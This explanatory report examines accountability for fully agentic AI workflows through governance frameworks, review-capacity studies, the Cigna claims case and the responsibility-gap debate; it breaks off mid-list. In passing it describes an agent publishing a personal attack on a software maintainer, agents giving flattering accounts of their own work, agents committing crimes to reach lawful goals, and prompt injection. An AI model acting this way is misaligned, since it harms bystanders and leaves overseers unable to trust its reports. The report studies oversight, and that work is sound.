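# Whether a fully agentic workflow can have a meaningful accountable party

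## What accountability means and what a fully agentic workflow is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over several steps, using tools, to reach a goal someone has given it. Most current agents use a large language model to plan. Their tools may let them search a database, send an email or make a payment. Companies use agents for coding, customer service and office administration, and sometimes connect several so that one agent's output becomes the next agent's input.

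A fully agentic workflow is a business process in which AI agents do every step and humans approve individual actions only nominally or not at all. Such a process normally still has a nominal owner, the person named as its owner on the organisation chart, whether or not she reviews or controls it. If the agents do serious harm, somebody will ask her to account for it. Whether she, or anyone else in her place, can do so depends largely on what accountability is.

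### Accountability as a relationship

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper about the European Union, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". People used it for transparency, fairness, efficiency and good government in general, which made it hard to establish whether a given official was accountable. Bovens defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its own conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist.

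Scholars disagreed about whether accountability requires possible sanctions, since some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens held that the possibility of sanctions, even if no one ever imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He preferred the word "consequences" because "sanctions" suggests fines and courts, whereas a minister may lose her post under unwritten rules, and an official may suffer simply from having to explain himself on television.

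The definition excludes transparency and control, which companies often offer in place of accountability. A firm that publishes every log its agents produce is transparent and gives a forum useful material, but nobody is accountable unless a particular body examines the logs and can demand reasons. Control, such as a spending limit on a payment agent, directs conduct in advance, while accountability, for Bovens, works mainly after the fact and through explanation. Control and accountability do affect each other, because people who expect questions later tend to behave differently now.

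An AI agent can report what it did and respond to questions, which resembles what the actor does in the early stages of the accountability relationship. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, uses a similar definition and concludes that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI or discuss its actions with it, let alone sanction it; he treats this as something to improve. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think that part of the problem is permanent. Nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, and punishment is pointless for a system that cannot experience or internalise it. An operator can switch an agent off or retrain it, but that is closer to repairing a machine than to holding anyone to account. This report therefore looks for an accountable person or organisation.

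### Liability, blame and putting things right

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without blame or control. It can also be met without accountability, as when a firm pays a victim in full but explains nothing to anybody. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 lawyers in the country to discuss agents, and the resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), treats accountability, compensation for victims and deterrence as separate considerations in deciding who should be liable.

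Blame is a response to a person we judge morally responsible for something bad. Causing something bad is not enough to make a person morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that she is to blame.

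The duty to put things right is forward-looking and doesn't depend on finding someone to blame. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2024, told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had programmed it to say this. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard under which the agency behind such a system must still fix the system's mistakes and compensate anyone harmed. The duty arises because the system has a clear owner, so it can apply to a city even if its officials did nothing blameworthy.

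### Four tests

A meaningful accountable party is a person or organisation that passes four tests. Three follow from Bovens's definition, and one comes from moral philosophy.

**The party can be identified.** Without an identifiable actor, there is no accountability relationship. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, published a personal attack on a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib after its proposed code was rejected. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the agent's operator could not be identified for over a week, during which the only visible author was the software.

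**The party can explain the outcome.** This includes justification, so the party must be able to tell a forum why the workflow ran as it did and why anyone thought its safeguards were adequate. A list of timestamps showing that one agent called another would not be enough.

**The party could have prevented the outcome.** This requirement comes from the two conditions that philosophers usually place on moral responsibility, control and knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes. Suppose John presses a button that he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. John controlled his action, but he did not know what he was doing, and this seems to excuse him. Bovens's seven elements do not require that the party could have prevented the outcome.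 A minister can answer to parliament for something done by a civil servant she has never met.

John's ignorance excuses him less if he threw away the instruction booklet unread. Most philosophers accept that ignorance is no excuse when it is the person's own fault, which matters for a manager who never looks at what her agents do. The third test therefore has to cover earlier decisions, such as whether to deploy the agents and how much they may spend. Some philosophers object that John is culpable for discarding the booklet only if he knew at the time that he was doing wrong, but that standard would excuse many careless people. The third test uses the more common standard of what someone could reasonably have foreseen.

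Harry Frankfurt challenged the idea that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. In his example, Jones does something on his own initiative, while Black stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones has no alternative, yet he seems responsible. If the example works, it is because Jones acts for his own reasons. A nominal owner who never saw a payment had no reasons of her own for making it, so the example gives little support for holding her responsible.

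**The party can face consequences.** Following Bovens, these need only be possible, and they may be informal. But they have to reach the party itself. A manager does not meet this condition if her employer absorbs every loss and never asks her about it.

### How much a human approves

The definition of a fully agentic workflow turns on human approval, and approval comes in degrees. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is guidance for organisations that use agents, distinguishes four levels:

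- The agent proposes, and a human reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and a human work together. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the human can take over at any time.
- The agent operates and needs approval only at critical steps or failures, for instance a payment above a preset amount.
- The agent operates without approval while a human observes, perhaps auditing its actions afterwards.

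A fully agentic workflow operates at the fourth level, though a company's policies may describe it as more closely supervised. If a manager clicks "approve" on every purchase order with no time to read any of them, the workflow is at the fourth level even if the policy places it at the first. This is rubber-stamp oversight, in which a person gives approval without the time, information or authority to decide otherwise.

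Approving only results is a harder case. IMDA's discussion paper mentions a company whose agents buy goods while humans review the purchases once a week. If the company's contracts gave it the right to reverse any purchase within that week, the reviewer could still decide whether to keep each order. Otherwise, she would mostly be reviewing purchases she couldn't reverse, and the workflow would be fully agentic between reviews.

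Autonomy is also different from the range of things an agent can do, which IMDA's framework calls its action-space. An agent that summarises files without supervision may be fully autonomous and nearly harmless. By contrast, the framework lists payments among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval. It also notes that continuous oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

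Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that engineers call a system "autonomous" when it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers after Kant use the word for a rational being that can give itself moral law. Current agents are autonomous only in the engineers' sense. Medsker and Virmani argue that explaining a failure by the system's "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from the people who set its permissions and authorised its deployment.

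### An invented example: the purchasing workflow

In this invented case, a company uses five AI agents to buy its supplies. The first identifies what the company needs, the second chooses suppliers, the third negotiates terms, the fourth places the orders and the fifth pays. Together they make 2,000 orders a day. One named manager owns the workflow and has 30 minutes a day for it, or less than a second per order. The company bought the agents from a software vendor, which built them on another firm's language model. One day the agents pay a large sum to a fraudulent supplier, and no human sees the order before the payment goes out.

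This is a simple arrangement by current standards. In Farrar's article, Weinstock describes one agent distributing a task across thousands of specialised subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. But even with only five agents in a row, the payment in the example involves many parties, including all seven kinds of actor named in IMDA's discussion paper.

| Actor | What it does or controls | In the purchasing example |
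|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model, tests its safety and limits its uses | The firm whose model the agents run on |
| Tooling provider | Supplies the tools that agents call, with their access controls | The maker of the link to the payment system |
| Platform provider | Offers a platform for building agents and sets its terms | The service on which the vendor built the agents |
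| System provider | Builds the agent system, including its task sequence and approval features | The software vendor |
| Deployer | Uses the system for its own business; sets permissions and oversight procedures | The company |
| End user | Sets goals, monitors the agents and approves actions at designated points | The purchasing manager |
| Third parties | Have little control, but can challenge a decision or seek a remedy | Other suppliers, and anyone else whom the payment harms |

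IMDA offers these roles as archetypes, and one organisation can fill several of them. If the company had built its own agents, it would be both system provider and deployer. The parties also differ in what they know and control. The model developer can shape the model's general behaviour but has little idea that it will be used to buy supplies, while the company knows exactly what the agents are for but has much less control over the model.

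A forum that looks at this table faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which an outsider cannot easily tell who contributed what. He describes four ways to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account. It can hold the person at the top to account, who answers for everyone below and can question them in turn. It can hold any one member accountable for the whole organisation, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair. Or it can judge each individual by what he or she contributed.

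Naming an owner for the purchasing workflow resembles the second strategy but fits it poorly. A minister who takes the blame for her department can call in her officials, demand reasons and discipline them, but the purchasing manager can't do this with the five agents beneath her. Under the fourth strategy, she is almost blameless for the payment itself because she contributed nothing to it, though she may have to explain why she accepted the job on those terms.

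### Two answers in dispute

One answer is that the company is always accountable because the law makes it so. IMDA's discussion paper starts from the position that people and companies are accountable for their actions whether or not they use AI to take them. The company chose to deploy the agents and let them pay suppliers, and a court can easily identify it. Medsker and Virmani's argument also supports this answer, since every permission the agents used traces back to a human decision.

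IMDA's lawyers would not go as far as "always", though. Most of them thought existing private law could deal with many cases. But they also expected victims to have serious trouble proving who caused what, and they left open who should bear a loss when every actor had taken reasonable care and an agent still did something unforeseen. A judgment against the company would settle who pays, but it would not by itself show that anyone there could explain the payment or could have stopped it.

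The rival answer is that naming someone on a form does not make that person accountable. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases in which someone is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. Their evidence for this condition is thin. They drew up 20 conditions under which AI accountability is unachievable, based on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, but nominal responsibility rests on three coded passages in the papers and three in the interviews. If one accepts the third test, however, the idea hardly needs a survey to support it. Other writers go further and argue that there can be a responsibility gap, in which harm has been done but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible.

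Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no amount of effort produces accountability while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays as it is, but that the arrangement can change. The purchasing case still leaves open whether the company passes the second and third tests as well as the first and fourth, and whether any redesign short of putting humans back into every order would let the manager pass them too.

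## How much a human owner can review, and how carefully people do it

The purchasing manager's agents place 2,000 orders a day. If a proper check takes three minutes, long enough to look up the supplier and compare the price with earlier orders, checking every order would take 100 hours a day. She has 30 minutes, which is enough to check ten orders (0.5%) properly or to spend 0.9 seconds on each of the 2,000.

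The company could hire more reviewers. If each of them checked orders for eight solid hours a day, it would need 12 or 13 people, which rather defeats the purpose of buying the agents, and twice as many if the agents' volume doubled. Companies that run agents already report the problem. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners, who said that organisations find it hard to keep humans overseeing every agent and every decision. (Both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so they have an interest in the finding.)

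If the manager spends the half hour checking ten orders, she can explain afterwards how she picked them, whether by sampling or by a payment threshold, and what she looked for. If she spends it clicking through all 2,000, she can explain almost nothing, yet the company's records will show 2,000 approvals in her name.

### Why checking gets worse with practice

Errors in a decent purchasing system are rare, and a reviewer who seldom finds one learns not to expect any. If one order in 1,000 is bad, the agents place two bad orders a day, but a manager who carefully checks ten orders a day will find a bad one only about once every 100 working days. The manager will therefore go months at a time without seeing any sign of a problem.

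Under these conditions people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Green (2021) reviews the research in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. People miss problems because the system raised no alert, and they follow a system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Experts do this too, and training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. For example, police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

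Most of that research is older than AI agents, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that used one. Claude Code is a coding agent that, in manual mode, asks for the user's permission before it runs commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

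Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated classifier it had built to replace the prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. Humans caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default, and the testers were not protecting anything of their own. A manager guarding her company's money might check more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated ought to be unusually careful, and a plainly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a plausible invoice from a fraudulent supplier. A motivated reviewer would probably do better than 13.6%, but she would have to do far better to be a reliable safeguard.

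Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, most of which a careful reviewer would also approve. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which is more revealing. A plan describes what the agent would build, and developers usually have opinions about that. People do seem to object when they are asked about something they can judge and care about.

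Experienced users also let the agent run without any approvals more often than new users, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20%, according to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study from February 2026. The difference could reflect well-founded trust, fatigue or both. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and in August Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

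Replacing a bad human check with a better automatic one makes sense if the aim is to stop harmful actions, but it does not produce an accountable party. Somebody still has to answer for the decision to rely on a classifier, and for the 11% of dangerous commands it let through.

### What the reviewer cannot see

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may lack the facts she needs. The purchasing manager sees an order for toner from an approved supplier, but the second agent approved that supplier hours earlier, perhaps based on a web page she has never seen. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed this problem. It says effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. A supervisor who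 sees only the final output may lack that information, because the important event happened in an earlier step and another company may hold the logs. These findings are expert judgement, not measurements, but they describe the purchasing workflow well.

Refusing is also more work than approving, which takes one click. To refuse an order, the manager has to find out what is wrong with it, explain her decision and perhaps delay a colleague's delivery. If the order turns out to be fine, she has done all this for nothing. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted the classifier because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off permission checks altogether.

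A manager short of time will ask for a summary, and in a fully agentic workflow the agents write it. The summary will leave out any error the agents failed to notice, and it may make their work look better than it was. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent may present a confident narrative of its work, which encourages automation bias in the reader.

Asking the agents to explain themselves may not help either. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. The company can at least check a purchasing summary against its bank statements. If nobody does, the manager can only repeat the agents' account of the workflow, and she would struggle to answer a follow-up question.

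### When output doubled and reviewers fell behind

Software companies record who reviewed what, so they offer the best evidence of what happens over a longer period. Developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year.

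Over ten months, the company's average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mostly by having AI tools do the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
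| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Quality did not then collapse, as the most pessimistic view of human oversight would have predicted. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository. Nor had reviewers simply approved AI-written work without checking it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

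This is good evidence that human review can be reduced without a sudden drop in quality, but weaker evidence that quality did not fall at all. Reversals don't capture unnoticed defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain. The company also decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and may have labelled the safer ones. He et al. therefore say they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

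The result also applies only partly to purchasing. A developer had chosen the task for each pull request and could perhaps explain the change, but no human chooses the toner supplier. A team can usually reverse a bad code change, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

Other data confirm that reviewers are stretched. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Humans there reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, reviewer comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted work and to 46% on the rest. Since both fell, overload may explain more of the decline than any special trust in AI. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that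 most pull requests people had made with AI closed without explicit review, and that work by contributors with little stake in the code got through with less scrutiny than work by core members. None of these figures measures how many errors reviewers missed.

### Signing in batches at Cigna

People were already approving machine output in bulk before AI agents. In many American states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that for some of these reviews, the insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to compare each treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flag mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000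 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months.

Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented the process, which it described as simple code-matching software and not artificial intelligence. It said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. It also said that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims involved, and that doctors could resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

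This reply is partly persuasive. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor may need very little time to see that the diagnosis code on a claim is not covered. But then she isn't exercising the medical judgement that was the reason for requiring a doctor. ProPublica described a case in which Cigna refused to pay for a patient's vitamin D test because it was "not medically necessary". The test had confirmed a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the patient's medical record and found that the test had been justified.

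Employers can also set the pace for reviewers who do open the file. A later ProPublica article reported that Cigna's other reviews had a target of four minutes for some requests. Medical directors complained that they could not do a good job in that time.

Patients sued Cigna. According to Courthouse News, a federal judge dismissed their main claim for benefits in March 2025 but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The parties were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, with a trial set for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate. The named defendants are Cigna companies and include none of the doctors who signed.

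### Can a human check make things worse?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding almost any human involvement. Another 14 stress that a human has discretion to disagree with the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input but do not define it precisely.

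Green starts from evidence that people are poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes. He argues that rules permitting an algorithm if someone oversees it therefore let agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to improve or reject. When such a system fails, its vendors and the agency's leaders can blame the employee who should have caught the error. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The vendors blamed the people using the system, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any human checks work, and to let the public review and approve the decision.

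Green concedes that oversight sometimes works. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening algorithm's errors. Results can also improve when people have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's. He considers how much oversight can improve an open empirical question, but doubts that it can improve much, because agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms outperform people, and then ask the same people to check them.

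That doubt applies less to purchasing. Confirming that a bank account belongs to a registered supplier is much easier than negotiating a contract, so the manager can usefully check the agents without being a better buyer than they are. Mistaken refusals also do less harm there. Green cites evidence that judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and so kept more people in jail, whereas a manager who wrongly stops an order usually causes only a delay.

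Green also holds that oversight rules would weaken leaders' accountability even if the human checks were reliable, because the rules shift attention to the person doing the checking. This seems too strong. A court or regulator can question the reviewer and still ask who gave her 2,000 orders to review in half an hour, and the Cigna plaintiffs sued the company itself. His point works better as a warning that leaders will blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

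### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for a system over which she had only limited control. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the human takes the damage and the technology's reputation is protected.

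Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and the reading they relied on was misleading. This made the accident much worse. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters. Newspapers still blamed the accident on human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident.

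In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots failed to recover from the stall that followed, and all 228 people on board died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish attributes this focus partly to American regulations. They make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, if the autopilot hands over control as designed and the plane crashes, only the pilot can count as having failed.

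Elish does not say that the operators did nothing wrong, and she notes that automation has made flying considerably safer. She also does not think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients felt pain, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the accidents. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they appear to have had a chance to stop it. Elish studies public perception, so her cases do not establish who would be legally liable, though she expects perceptions to influence official reports and the law.

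The purchasing manager could be in either position. If the agents pay without asking her, she resembles the Therac-25 technician, who had no information to act on, and people will tend to question the company and its vendor instead. If the company makes her click "approve" on every order, she seems to have had a chance to stop the payment. Because she had only 0.9 seconds to decide, her click adds almost no protection against fraud, but it gives an investigator a record of who approved the payment and when.

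## The argument that nobody can be responsible for what the agents do

Some philosophers think that when a machine is autonomous enough, there may be nobody who is responsible for what it does, and a paper from 2026 offers a mathematical proof of a similar claim. If they are right, and the purchasing manager's click doesn't make her responsible for the fraudulent payment, her employer and the vendor that built the agents may not be responsible either.

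### Matthias and the learning machine

The term "responsibility gap" goes back to 2004, when Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, considered machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she had control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, control passes from the manufacturer to the operator, because the manual tells the operator what the machine will do. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
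3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to surroundings that its maker never sees. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it is too fast, because it has information the supervisor lacks, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be responsible.

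One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap.

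The fourth step fits the purchasing workflow very well. Matthias remarks that if every machine could have a human expert controlling it, nobody would need the machine. The third step needs some updating, because an agent that learns nothing can still act in ways nobody predicted. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) lists other ways an agent may depart from its user's instructions, including plain errors and prompt injection, in which a third party inserts its own instructions into what the agent reads.

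The third step is weak because it rules out only the prediction of particular errors. Matthias accepts that people can predict learning machines statistically, but he thinks this doesn't help, because even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, a particular error can still happen. But a company that expects one order in 1,000 to be bad knows enough to limit payments to new suppliers, even if it doesn't know which order it will be. Matthias also concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. His argument may show that nobody controlled the particular payment, but it leaves open whether somebody is responsible for letting the agents make payments at all.

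### Sparrow and the war crime

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something we would normally call a war crime. He ruled out the designers because they built the weapon to make its own choices, the commanding officer because the officer could not control those choices, and the machine because punishing it makes little sense.

Matthias accepts the machines and asks for new moral and legal rules. Sparrow rejects them because he keeps the old rule that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that an army acts unethically if it uses weapons for which nobody can answer, and that killing people this way treats them "like vermin".

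Sparrow's conclusion depends on that extra premise, which is open to dispute. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) points out that whether an army has spared civilians depends on whom its weapons kill, not on whether anyone is to blame afterwards. He adds that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, and that autonomous weapons might conceivably be better at this. The premise is also much less plausible for office work, since few people would say that a company must never make a payment unless somebody could be blamed if it went wrong.

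### Many hands

Matthias and Sparrow describe cases in which nobody had enough control, whereas in the problem of many hands, many people each had a little. Suppose the vendor's second agent trusts whatever it reads on a supplier's website, the company never set a limit for first payments, and the manager never asked what the agents checked. The vendor, the company and the manager could each have stopped the fraud, but each can say with some justification that the others' mistakes mattered more.

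The problem is older than AI. Political theorists described it in public bodies decades ago, and in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) note that any large bureaucracy or company can produce it. They think AI makes it worse by adding contributors and making each contribution harder to see. Their example is an automated car, whose behaviour may depend on its driver, its manufacturer, two software companies, a standards agency and the recorded driving of strangers.

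AI agents can also hire people for physical tasks, and Krook describes a website for this called RentAHuman. One agent advertised for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. That was harmless, but an agent could divide a crime into errands like this, and the people hired for them might have no idea what they were part of.

A good investigation can do more about the problem of many hands than about Matthias's responsibility gap. With full records, a forum might work out that the vendor contributed most and the manager least. If Matthias is right, though, full records would only confirm that nobody had control.

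### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate wrongly treats responsibility as one thing. They distinguish four kinds, each of which can be absent without the others. The examples in the last column apply their definitions to the purchasing workflow.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame, because nobody had the necessary intention, knowledge or control | Nobody knew about the payment or could reasonably have prevented it |
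| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The manager can't tell an honest supplier why the agents preferred a fraudster |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | The buyer is a city, and the vendor won't tell the council how its agents work |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to do it | The vendor's engineers regard fraud as the buyer's problem, and the buyer assumes that they have dealt with it |

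Matthias wrote about the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call him a fatalist because he presents that gap as new and impossible to close, and they disagree on both points. Distinguishing between kinds of gap is useful here because they have different causes. Software that explains an agent's choices might help the manager answer the honest supplier, but it would not make the vendor's engineers care about fraud. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather design the whole arrangement, including the people, to respond to human reasons and suit human abilities, which they call "meaningful human control".

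### Königs: carelessness is still carelessness

Königs accepts that responsibility gaps might exist but complains that nobody has said when they occur. He counts a case as a gap only if nobody is to blame for what a machine did and the machine's autonomy is the reason.

He imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle. She can't control it once it has left or predict with any precision what it will do, and she has made no effort to find or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures some bystanders. She is plainly to blame, and its unpredictability would be an odd excuse, since that was a reason to be more careful. So a responsibility gap can arise only if everyone took proper care and nobody meant any harm. But then it is hard to see what difference the autonomy makes, because people who handle an ordinary machine with proper care are not to blame for its accidents either.

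Königs's argument also answers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's worry that people who can escape blame will do less to prevent harm, because on his account only people who have already taken care escape blame. He also separates blame from a moral duty to compensate, and suggests that it may be fair to make someone pay even if she is blameless.

Königs's argument removes most of the culpability gap in the purchasing case. A company that lets agents pay unknown suppliers without a limit, and gives the only human almost no time to watch them, looks much like his engineer. Somebody is therefore to blame, though the manager may be less to blame than whoever made those decisions.

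His argument works less well for crimes that require intent. Krook discusses a case in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. The user may have been careless, but carelessness is not criminal intent, and the agent legally has no guilty mind. Krook thinks this leaves a gap that only law reform can close.

Königs also admits that it may be unclear how much care a new and unpredictable technology demands, so people will sometimes get more blame than they deserve and sometimes less. He thinks this makes it hard to find the responsible person, but doesn't show that there isn't one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take the same difficulty more seriously. They discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They reply that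 nobody has settled what counts as reasonable precautions for AI.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a gap nobody needs to worry about is a contradiction in terms. This seems to be mostly a dispute about words, because Königs had already said that if a gap is by definition a problem, then he is claiming that there are no gaps.

Königs's argument does not close the other three gaps, because it concerns blame. A company could be clearly negligent and still be unable to explain why its second agent approved the supplier. Careless people deserve blame, but that does not ensure that anyone notices a duty in time. Königs also leaves the problem of many hands unresolved, setting it aside as a separate issue.

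### Tigard: if nobody fits, nothing is missing

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, on the grounds that moral responsibility is a flexible practice. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarises part of the case as a dilemma. If we can trace what a machine did to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, then nobody is, so the demand for someone to blame was a mistake and there is again no gap.

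The second half of the dilemma works for earthquakes but is less convincing for a business process, because the purchasing company chose a process in which no human would see the payment. If nobody there is a suitable target for blame, the victims can reasonably complain about that choice. Even when blame is inappropriate, a supplier who lost business can still want an explanation. So Tigard's argument may remove the culpability gap, but it leaves both accountability gaps and does nothing to make people take precautions.

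*Find the Gap* (2024) supports Tigard's view that a lack of full knowledge or control cannot by itself leave nobody responsible, since people routinely act without them and we still hold one another responsible. But the paper also argues that Tigard never clearly explains what justifies these flexible practices. Without such an explanation, it is hard to tell a sensible extension of responsibility from the habit of blaming whoever was nearest.

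### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to replace this kind of argument with a proof. They model a group of humans and AI agents that influence one another, and ask whether anyone could divide responsibility for each type of outcome among the members. Each member gets a share between 0 and 1, and a legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

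- **Attributability.** A member can have a share only if it had some causal effect on the outcome.
- **Foreseeability Bound.** A member's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome given what the member knew and did. If that probability was 30%, the member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility.
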